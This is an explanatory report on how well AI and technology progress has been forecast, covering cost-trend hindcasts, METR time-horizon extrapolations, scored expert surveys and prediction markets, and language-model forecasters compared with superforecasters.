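Nagy and colleagues treated each departure from the trend line as temporary. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, assumed instead that shocks last. If a shortage makes a product 10% dearer this year, their forecast for next year starts from the higher price. In their model, the logarithm of cost is a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

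where μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is that year's random shock, with standard deviation K. The forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes, then adds τ times that estimate to the latest value to forecast τ years ahead.

This forecast can go wrong in two ways. Over τ years, τ new shocks accumulate, with a total variance of τK². The estimate of μ is also off, because it is an average of m past shocks and so has a variance of K²/m. Multiplying that mistake by τ years multiplies its variance by τ². Adding the two gives

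expected squared error ≈ K² × (τ + τ²/m)

With m = 5, the typical error is about 1.1K after one year, 3.2K after five and 10K after twenty. New shocks cause most of the error in short forecasts, but as the forecast gets longer, misjudging the rate becomes the larger source. The full formula also accounts for uncertainty in K.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies. They used only six years of data for each forecast, which let them make 6,391 forecasts at lead times of up to 20 years. The errors grew with lead time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. To match them, the researchers had to assume that a shock in one direction tends to be followed by another in the same direction. They chose the strength of this effect to fit the observed errors, so the good final match is weaker evidence than the growth of errors with lead time.

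Costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast at long lead times, although the bias was not statistically significant for lead times of up to 11 years. Forecasts improved with longer histories and were best with 16 yearly changes, the most the researchers tested in detail. This suggests that the underlying rates were fairly stable.

The selection of technologies makes the test somewhat easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped the 13, including crude oil and nuclear power, whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole period. A forecaster in the middle of that period couldn't have known which trends would last.

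Other tests give no reason to expect that errors always go in the same direction. In one study covered by *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, an exponential fitted to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014 gave error bands that contained all the counts from 2014 to 2018. In another, on six energy technologies, every method tested, including Moore's and Wright's laws, tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

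Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. The logarithm of transistor costs fell by 0.50 a year with a standard deviation of 0.24, while for American milk both figures were 0.02. If AI follows this pattern, its trends will be less predictable than those of most technologies in the sample. But the hindcasts concern costs, which differ from benchmarks because researchers choose a benchmark's tasks and have to replace them when they become too easy.

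### From one hour to twelve

METR's task horizon has become the best-known AI trend. To measure it, METR gives a model a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and fits a curve to its results:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR then plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons.

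Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, and METR puts its 50% horizon at 60 minutes. METR's published doubling time was then 207 days, or about seven months. Claude Opus 4.6 followed on 5 February 2026, 346 days later. The forecast for that date is therefore

60 minutes × 2^(346 ÷ 207) ≈ 191 minutes, or 3.2 hours

METR measured about 12 hours, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 3.8. It was still much closer than a forecast of no change, which would have been too low by a factor of 12.

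Measurement noise alone doesn't explain the miss. The forecast is below the entire 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon, which Cotra (2026) gives as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. When METR counted only tasks it had kept private, the horizon fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes, still more than twice the forecast.

METR also changed its method after publishing the 207-day rate. In January 2026 it enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228, and in March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised recent horizons by up to a quarter. The new tasks barely affected the starting point, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes on the original tasks. But they raised the horizon of GPT-5, a newer model, by 55%, so they may account for some of the apparent acceleration.

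The revised data gave faster doubling times, especially when METR left out older models. Starting from the same 60 minutes, each rate leads to a different forecast:

| Doubling time | Models and tasks used for the fit | Forecast for 5 February 2026 | Measured value ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | 3.2 hours | 3.8 |
| 165 days | 2023 to late 2025, original tasks | 4.3 hours | 2.8 |
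| 131 days | 2023 to late 2025, revised tasks | 6.3 hours | 1.9 |
| 109 days | 2024 to late 2025, original tasks | 9.0 hours | 1.3 |
| 89 days | 2024 to late 2025, revised tasks | 15 hours | 0.8 |

Only the 207-day rate was a forecast. METR estimated the others from models released during 2025, after the starting date, so the good fit of the 89-day rate doesn't show that anyone could have predicted 12 hours in February 2025.

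Newer models provide a rough test of the 89-day rate as well. In November 2026 METR published a new version of its chart. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The newest model in METR's January data was Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes. Extending the trend from there to Astra's release in early September 2026 gives about 49 hours at the 89-day rate and 14 hours at the 207-day rate. If a working week means 40 hours, the 89-day rate came much closer. However, the working-week figure is rounded, second-hand and based on yet another set of tasks.

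Cotra's forecast was between the two rates. In January 2026 she calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Since growth might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours and put her 80th percentile at about 40. By early March, after the Opus 4.6 result, she considered her software forecasts much too conservative.

### Choosing the start date and the tasks

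A trend line fitted from 2019 uses more data, but much of it may come from a period when AI improved more slowly. A line fitted from 2024 reflects recent conditions but has fewer points, so one unusual model can change its slope. The longer history worked better in Farmer and Lafond's data, but that holds only when the underlying rate is stable. Forecasters should therefore report results from several start dates, or, if they report only one, choose it before seeing which date gives the answer they prefer.

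The choice of tasks also affects the slope. For models released since 2023, METR's revision alone shortened the doubling time from 165 to 131 days. The horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while those of recent models rose, which made the line steeper. METR considers the new set better but thinks its tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two lines measure slightly different things.

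### When models outgrow the test

Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. Task horizons have no upper limit in principle, but measuring them requires sufficiently long tasks. METR's revised set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none over 30 hours. METR had estimated the human time for 26 of those 31 instead of measuring it.

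In March 2026 METR (2026) examined how much its time horizons depend on errors in task lengths and on the choice of curve. Its analysis suggests that 80% of the estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the true length, and 80% of individual timed attempts by people are within a factor of three. The longest tasks are probably shorter than METR had assumed, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. One rough correction would lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%.

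The shape of the fitted curve can make a model's estimated horizon fall when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6 failed a few tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR changed those failures to successes in the data, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve dropped more steeply without the failures on easy tasks.

These problems affect the latest point much more than the long-run slope. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) points out that a factor-of-two error in one horizon matters little across a range from seconds to hours. But an error that size makes it hard to tell from the last two or three models whether progress is speeding up. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

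The November update added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Changes of slope

The hindcasts suggest that most cost trends are stable enough to be useful, but a single change of slope can ruin a long-range forecast. In early 2026 *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that task horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Its author expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, used a large share of computing power and could no longer expand so fast.

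By November 2026 that slowdown had not appeared in reports of METR's results. Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is again a factor of 10 a year. His article misstates the original chart's doubling time as four months instead of seven, so the new figure deserves some caution. If it is right, horizons would grow from 40 hours for a model in September 2026 to one month, or 167 working hours, around April 2027. METR's original extrapolation reached that point in 2030.

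Growth could also keep accelerating. One argument is that an AI system able to do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so on this argument growth must at some point become faster than exponential. Suppose the next doubling takes 200 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings together then take 200 ÷ 0.1 = 2,000 days, and the horizon becomes infinite in about five and a half years. If each takes only 5% less time, the total is 4,000 days, or about eleven years. Little data exists on how quickly doubling times shrink, and METR notes that in one influential model this parameter can move the date of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

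METR estimates that the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled, which would change the slope of the trend. Before this estimate appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave even odds that companies would be able to replace all their human researchers with AI before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that he and his co-authors now all think this will probably happen in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. METR gave a wide range for the pace, so the evidence for the new slope is much weaker than the shift in dates suggests.

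### Epoch's index as a trend

Individual benchmarks have a short useful life, so Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many of them into a single scale for comparing models over time. Linking the benchmarks requires some models to have been tested on both old and new ones. Their results show how much harder the new benchmarks are, so later models can be placed on the same scale. The scale has no natural unit, so a forecaster who extends the trend to a future score must still work out what a model with that score could do.

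Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174. Extending the trend for reasoning models released before GPT-6 Astra would have given too low a forecast, as extending METR's 207-day rate did.

You can't tell from a high score alone whether the slope has changed or progress has made a single jump. Suppose a target is 100 points away and models gain 10 points a year. A one-off jump of 5 points brings the date forward by six months, from 10 years to 9.5, while doubling the slope brings it forward by five years. For a time, Anthropic's scores on the index were consistent with both readings. thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could see a jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. Adding Anthropic's internal models made the single-jump reading hard to defend, and raised the estimated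 speed-up since October 2025 from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Forecasters who fit a trend only to public releases can therefore miss a change that the developer can already see.

### Test tasks and real work

The longer tasks in METR's software set are still self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Horizons in other areas are very different, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight. The November update also included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

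Even in AI research, evidence from OpenAI shows a large gap between how AI performs on METR's tasks and on real work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks needing two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. If these tasks were as hard for AI as METR's, a system with a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks would be expected to complete well over half of them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data of this kind that extending METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening.

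OpenAI's figures support Naam more clearly on the level than on the rate. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to the two success rates for each month gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. At that rate the horizon doubles about every five months, slower than the 3.6 months reported on METR's tasks but faster than METR's original seven. The calculation uses only two dates and treats every task in a group as being of middling length. The success rates are also OpenAI's own estimates for its own products.

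## Asking people and models for probabilities of dated events

Organisations that forecast dated events usually collect many people's probabilities and combine them. Scored results for AI go back about ten years, to a 2016 survey of researchers. Language models have since been used to forecast too, and by late 2026 the best were about as accurate as highly skilled people on short-range questions.

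### Obtaining a probability

A survey asks a large group once, usually without rewarding accuracy. As in the HLMI surveys, the answers can depend on whether the question gives a probability and asks for a date, or gives a date and asks for a probability. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, gives the example of an AI-written song reaching the American top 40. Researchers who were asked when the chance would reach 50% said in ten years, but those who were asked for the chance within ten years gave a median of 27.5%. In a sample of ten such pairs of questions, fixing the date produced later forecasts in five, earlier ones in two and no difference in three.

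Tournaments ask many questions, most of which resolve within months, and score every answer. On the forecasting website Metaculus, players gain or lose points based on how well they forecast relative to others, which gives them a reason to research each question. Prizes for the top places can distort this incentive, because a player who is far behind may have a better chance of winning with exaggerated forecasts than with honest ones.

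In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as $1, if an event happens. A price of 30 cents then implies a probability of about 30%. Anyone who believes the chance is 50% expects to gain 20 cents on each contract they buy, and their buying pushes the price up. Fees and thin trading make prices less exact as estimates of probability. Prices can move quickly on news. On 27 June 2025 Elon Musk announced that his company would release its Grok 4 model just after 4 July, and the market's probability of a release by the end of the year jumped to between 95% and 99%.

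Language-model forecasters copy parts of how people forecast. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a model search the news independently, and each gives a probability with its reasons. A supervising model then looks for points where they disagree, searches further to settle them, and produces a single forecast. The last step corrects for the models' tendency to give probabilities too close to 50%. Letting the models choose their own searches improved the Brier score from 0.123 without any search to 0.114 on ForecastBench, a set of questions drawn from prediction markets and public data series.

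### Combining the answers

The simplest ways to combine forecasts are to take the median or the mean. Another is to average the log odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and convert the result back into a probability. An organiser can also give more weight to people with better past scores. Suppose three forecasters give an event chances of 2%, 20% and 50%:

| Method | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| Median | 20% |
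| Mean | 24% |
| Mean of log odds | 15% |
| Mean, with double weight for the forecaster who said 50% | 30.5% |

The three forecasts correspond to odds of 1/49, 1/4 and 1. Taking the mean of their log odds is equivalent to taking the cube root of the product of the odds, which gives odds of about 1/5.8, or a probability of 15%.

Averaging log odds is sensitive to forecasts near 0% or 100%. If the lowest forecast were 0.2% instead of 2%, the mean would barely change and the median would stay at 20%, but the probability from averaging log odds would halve to 7%. This sensitivity is useful if the forecaster has strong evidence but harmful if they are careless. A single forecast of 0% would force the combined probability to 0%.

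Alur and colleagues found that the median forecast scored better than the mean on a set of 498 ForecastBench questions. The difference was tiny for superforecasters (0.111 against 0.112) and larger for members of the public (0.145 against 0.159), probably because more of the public gave wild answers, which affect a mean more than a median.

Some organisers also move the combined forecast away from 50%, which is called extremising. For example, doubling the log odds turns 80% into 94%. People often share only part of their evidence, so a group may have reason to be more confident than its average member. Alur and colleagues consider a correction of this kind essential for language models. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a similar correction made a GPT-5.1 forecaster's Brier score 1.7% worse, while averaging ten runs of the same forecaster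 improved it by 6.6%.

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts, weighting them by past accuracy. *Through a Glass Darkly* (Alexander, 2023) cites forecaster Vasco Grilo's analysis, which compared these combined forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. If an event has happened in s of n past periods, the rule gives it a chance of (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2) in the next, so something that hasn't happened in eight years gets a 10% chance of happening in the ninth. Metaculus beat the rule by 0.88 points on the AI questions and 1.25 on all questions. AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, or the site may have chosen harder questions about it.

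The long-range forecasts swung widely even though they were weighted by past scores. After the release of GPT-3 in 2020, the forecast date for the easier of Metaculus's two main questions about general AI fell from 2055 to 2033. It then rose by about 15 years and fell again in April 2022, when Google published its PaLM model. Much of the first drop was apparently an overreaction.

### The 2016 survey, scored in 2023

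In 2016, 352 machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. For each task, they gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Patrick Levermore, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, checked the median answers in February 2023, six and a half years later. The survey had called a task feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year of deciding to try. Levermore allowed for that year by comparing public achievements up to February 2023 with the forecasts for five and a half years ahead. He estimated that the researchers had expected AI to be able to do about 9 of the tasks by then, and judged that it could do 10.

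Levermore's corrected analysis gives a Brier score of 0.21, which replaces the 0.19 in his earlier version. After a reader questioned his rulings, he changed two. He no longer counted beating the best StarCraft players as met, because the leading system could beat 99.8% of players but not the champions. He also decided that AI could now explain its moves in computer games, so the number of milestones met stayed at 10.

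Recalculating from his table gives 0.2125 and shows that the ruling on the explanation milestone caused the whole change. The researchers had effectively given the StarCraft milestone a 50% chance, so its squared error was 0.25 whether or not it was met. They had given the explanation milestone only a 10% chance, so counting it as met raised its squared error from 0.01 to 0.81.

Other rulings are open to dispute. Levermore counted the milestone of earning high marks for a high-school essay as unmet, because he had found no essay written entirely by ChatGPT that had done so. Alexander counted it as met in 2023, and using his ruling would raise the Brier score to 0.24. Critics also doubted whether AI had met the milestone of writing simple Python code to sort a list, because the system was supposed to receive only a specification and some examples, and language models had seen sorting programs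 in training. Counting that milestone as unmet would lower the score to 0.19. Levermore's 90% range for the number of milestones met was 7 to 15.

The researchers were better at predicting how many milestones AI would meet than which ones. If they had given every milestone the same 28% chance, which implies that AI would meet 9 of the 32, they would have scored 0.216, almost the same as their actual score. This was partly because Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability given, so a milestone with a 10% chance after five years and a 50% chance after ten counted as 10%. AI met six of the 24 milestones he scored at 10%, three of the seven at 50%, and the only one at 90%, which was winning at poker.

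As a check, Levermore made every forecast 1.5 times longer, which worsened the score to 0.27, and then 1.5 times shorter, which worsened it to 0.29. He also assigned the forecasts to tasks at random once, which gave 0.31, though the average over many random assignments would be about 0.27 under his scoring method. The actual forecasts scored better than that, so the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first. AI progressed faster than they expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

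### The same questions in 2022

In summer 2022 Katja Grace, who had run the first survey, put the same questions to about 740 researchers, only 45 of whom had answered in 2016. Their forecasts were much less accurate than the 2016 ones. An AI system had beaten professional poker players in 2019, but the median respondent expected that milestone in 2027. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey ended, and the judges Alexander consulted ruled that it met five more milestones, which respondents had put between four and ten years away.

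Alexander published his grades less than a year after the survey, when nearly all the forecast dates were still in the future. He counted nine milestones that had arrived earlier than expected and none that had arrived later, but a check that early was almost certain to find this pattern. Eight of the nine fell outside the respondents' 90% ranges, which is better evidence that the forecasts were too late. If each of the 32 tasks had just under a 10% chance of arriving that early, only about three would be expected to do so.

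Respondents may have given lengths of time that sounded reasonable. The median forecast date moved three years between the surveys. It would have moved six years if respondents had called a moderately hard task "about six years away" each time, and not at all if they had kept to fixed dates. If this explanation is right, the good result from 2016 was partly luck, because many tasks that sounded moderately hard happened to take about six years.

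### Two forecasts that were far too low

In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt published forecasts he had commissioned from the company Hypermind. Its forecasters predicted the best scores AI models would reach on several benchmarks by June 2022. They expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. They slightly overestimated progress on a test of whether image classifiers can resist deliberately misleading pictures.

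The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and the rest mostly subject experts, made forecasts, tried to persuade one another in teams, and then revised their forecasts. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. Both groups did badly. The experts gave the result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but one event can't show which group is better in general.

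### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The most detailed recent record is the AI Digest survey of 421 people, which covered five benchmarks. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The figures in brackets are the updated starting scores:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
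| SWE-Bench Verified, programming | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was wrong by about 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change from the updated starting scores would have been wrong by about 30. On SWE-Bench Verified, the median missed by 7 points and the no-change forecast by 9, so almost all of the median's advantage came from the other three benchmarks.

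The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly because the survey combined two groups of forecasts that erred in opposite directions. According to Epoch AI, the median before o3's release was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it. The updated starting score of 24% also came from OpenAI's own test, while Epoch AI measured the final result. Epoch AI often gets lower scores, and its best score for o3 was 18.7%.

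The largest forecasting error was on Cybench. Some respondents focused on how hard the tasks were and didn't extend the trend in scores, while others doubted that companies would report high scores. On SWE-Bench Verified, respondents expected companies to train hard for such a popular test and scores to rise quickly towards the ceiling. Epoch AI found these arguments reasonable and couldn't fully explain why the result was lower than forecast.

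People could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of these ranges contained it. This is good calibration for a group whose members often disagreed, but it depends on only five outcomes. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing, and the 81% may still be based on the old result.

Some results are hard to compare with the starting scores, because the RE-Bench result used only five of the benchmark's seven tasks and OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. The respondents also did not represent AI researchers in general. Most heard of the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Almost three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, typically five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.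 AI Digest has also run a survey for 2026.

### A panel that answers repeatedly

One-off surveys make it hard to tell whether opinion has changed or different people have answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel therefore surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters repeatedly. Its fifth round came out in February 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes the institute's summary that AI systems are expected to overtake the best human forecasters within a few years. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argues that the full report differed greatly from that summary.

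Many of the panel's forecasts are for distant dates, but some already look slow. The median expert's date for eight-hour software tasks, for example, is 2030. If AI reached that level as late as mid-2030, METR's 80% horizon would be doubling about every three years from May 2026, compared with about every seven months on the older trend. The experts may have expected a slowdown, or had messier tasks in mind than METR's. The question is still open, so the forecast can't be scored yet.

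### Do forecasters always underestimate AI?

The results so far do not support such a general claim:

| Forecasters | Period | What they predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 352 researchers | 2016 to early 2023 | 32 tasks | Right on the total; too slow on text and code, too fast on games and robotics |
| Hypermind forecasters | August 2021 to June 2022 | MATH and MMLU scores | Too slow, especially on MATH |
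| Hypermind forecasters | August 2021 to June 2022 | Robustness of image classifiers | Slightly too fast |
| About 740 researchers | Mid-2022 to mid-2023 | The same 32 tasks | Too slow |
| Superforecasters and experts | 2022 to 2025 | Mathematical Olympiad gold | Too slow, superforecasters more so |
| 421 survey respondents | Around the start of 2025 to its end | Five benchmarks | Close on two, too slow on two, too fast on one |

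The claim holds best for forecasts made in 2021 and 2022 about language and mathematics. The errors in those forecasts are not independent, because forecasters in all three groups failed to foresee how much language models would improve. The claim holds less well for robotics and games. In mid-2023 AI still hadn't beaten the best human players at Angry Birds, although the researchers in 2016 had been 90% sure that it would. Levermore suspects that no leading laboratory had seriously tried.

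People who follow AI closely have usually made better forecasts than superforecasters or the public, as Todd also found. The AI Digest respondents, who followed the field closely, underestimated companies' revenue, but their benchmark forecasts showed no consistent bias.

Shifting every forecast earlier would therefore be a poor correction, because it would have improved the forecasts for MATH in 2021 but worsened those for SWE-Bench Verified in 2025. The same forecaster can also err in both directions, as Cotra did by overestimating benchmark scores and underestimating task horizons.

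### Language models as forecasters

Language models were poor forecasters at first. *Foresight Arena* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Schoenegger and Park in which GPT-4's forecasts in a live tournament were not significantly better than assigning 50% to every question. Researchers then gave models access to news and combined several answers. In an early ForecastBench comparison, the best models had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecasts on market questions, compared with 0.121 for the public and 0.096 for superforecasters. By mid-2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reported that the best models appeared to beat the Metaculus crowd but were still significantly worse than expert forecasters.

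Later that year, Bridgewater's system scored 0.108 on 498 ForecastBench questions and superforecasters scored 0.111, a difference that isn't statistically significant. On 1,610 harder questions from heavily traded markets, the system scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111. A combination of the two beat either alone, so the system's forecasts contained some information that the market price didn't reflect. These are the developers' own tests.

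Tests on past events can also leak the answers. A search for "Google stock price analysis" might return an article written after the forecast date, even if the search tool is supposed to exclude it. Alur and colleagues checked samples of their search results and estimated that about 1.65% contained information from after the forecast date. To avoid the problem, they also tested their system on prediction markets that were still open. Its forecasts were competitive with the market prices, but the sample was small.

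ForecastBench now scores forecasters on a scale where 50 equals always forecasting 50% and 100 is perfect. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that on 20 April 2026 superforecasters scored 70.9 and the best AI system scored 67.9. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, built by Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time.

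This is weaker evidence than a direct contest would be, because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving models with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, but the institute itself says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

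Some of the apparent skill on ForecastBench may come from information supplied with the questions. Entrants can see the current market price on questions taken from prediction markets, so a system can do well by copying it. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026), examined 527 forecasters as of 11 August. Of those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 did worse than the price they had seen. None, including the superforecasters, clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests.

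Metaculus compares people and AI systems on the same questions at the same time. Its tournaments match a team of professional forecasters, called Pros, against the ten best AI forecasting systems, or bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros won. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' scores as:

- −11.3 and −8.9 in the last two quarters of 2024
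- −17.7 and −20.0 in the first two quarters of 2025
- −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026.

The summer gap is far too small to show that the Pros were better (p = 0.935), but the test is also too noisy to show that the two sides were equal. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot, so the best individual forecasters were still people. Selecting the bots mattered a great deal, since a team of all 274, which included many weak forecasters, scored much worse, at −12.08.

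Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open competition, on 5 September 2026. Luck helps decide who finishes first among hundreds of entrants, so the cup is a less precise comparison than the matches against the Pros. The results have nevertheless changed sceptics' minds. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he considers them close.

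In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would overtake the site's community by April 2026 and the Pros by mid-2027. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's results and about 80 outside sources, still ranked the Pros first, with bots slightly behind the community. It relied partly on a leaderboard of ordinary models using a standard prompt, which are weaker than the specialised systems that won the cup. The projected date for overtaking the Pros has not arrived, but the summer result suggests the projection was not too optimistic.

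These scores cover politics, economics and many other subjects, so they are only indirect evidence of how well models forecast AI milestones. A model's separate forecasts can also contradict one another. Yuan and colleagues note that a system may give a candidate a higher chance of winning by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%, even though every win by the larger margin is also a win by the smaller one. They trained a second model to reconcile related forecasts by comparing the reasoning behind them. This removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency, depending on the measure, and improved the Brier score by 9.3%.

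Most of the scored questions also have short lead times. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids the wait for long-range results by asking models about the future of simulated civilisations in the strategy game Freeciv. Across nine models, the average Brier score rose from 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead to 0.287 at 150 turns, and was 0.264 at 210. At 150 and 210 turns, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%, which would score 0.25. Only ten people took part in the human trial, too few to compare with the models, and the game's computer-controlled players follow fixed rules, unlike real companies and governments.

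## What scored technology forecasts since the 1960s show

Researchers have graded several collections of old technology forecasts against what happened. These studies, unlike hindcasts of cost curves, test forecasts that people published at the time, often looking 20 to 50 years ahead. The hit rates range from below 10% to above 75%, and much of that spread comes from differences in grading.

### The Delphi method

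Olaf Helmer and his colleagues at RAND developed the Delphi method to question a panel of experts without letting them meet. The organisers send each expert a questionnaire, then share the answers with the whole panel without names, along with the reasons experts gave for extreme answers. The experts can then revise their forecasts, usually over several rounds. Because the experts don't know who wrote what, a famous or eloquent member has less influence than in a meeting.

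Gordon and Helmer published the first Delphi forecasts in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). Their panels covered six subjects, including scientific breakthroughs, automation and population, and looked up to 50 years ahead. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports RAND's extensive experiments on group judgement, but these ran for only a spring and a summer, so they couldn't show how well Delphi panels predict events decades away.

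The 1964 study is much better known for its method than for its accuracy. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) found only two earlier assessments with data on forecasts more than 25 years ahead. Neither covers the 1964 panels, but one tests a later Delphi forecast. In 1981 researchers described 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. When Parente and Anderson-Parente checked in 2011, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time. The panel probably had some skill, but 18 predictions from one field are weak evidence about Delphi in general.

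### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Eight reviewers graded the list for Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) and judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely.

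Kahn and Wiener's confidence was a bigger problem than their hit rate. In an evaluation published by the foundation Coefficient Giving, Luke Muehlhauser interprets them as 90% to 95% sure of each innovation. If they had given all 100 a 90% chance and 45 had happened, their Brier score would have been 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

The reviewers judged about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications correct, but fewer than about half of those in every other field. Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because its capabilities were already rising steadily in 1967 while its costs fell. He advises forecasters to look for such sustained trends.

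Kay lists some of the failures among the same Hudson Institute forecasts. Cities have no artificial moons to light them, people have little influence on the weather, and nobody lives in undersea colonies. Automated grocery and department stores are technically feasible, but he writes that people don't want them. Kay thinks anyone in 1966 who had extended past progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened. They would have expected too little only in electronics.

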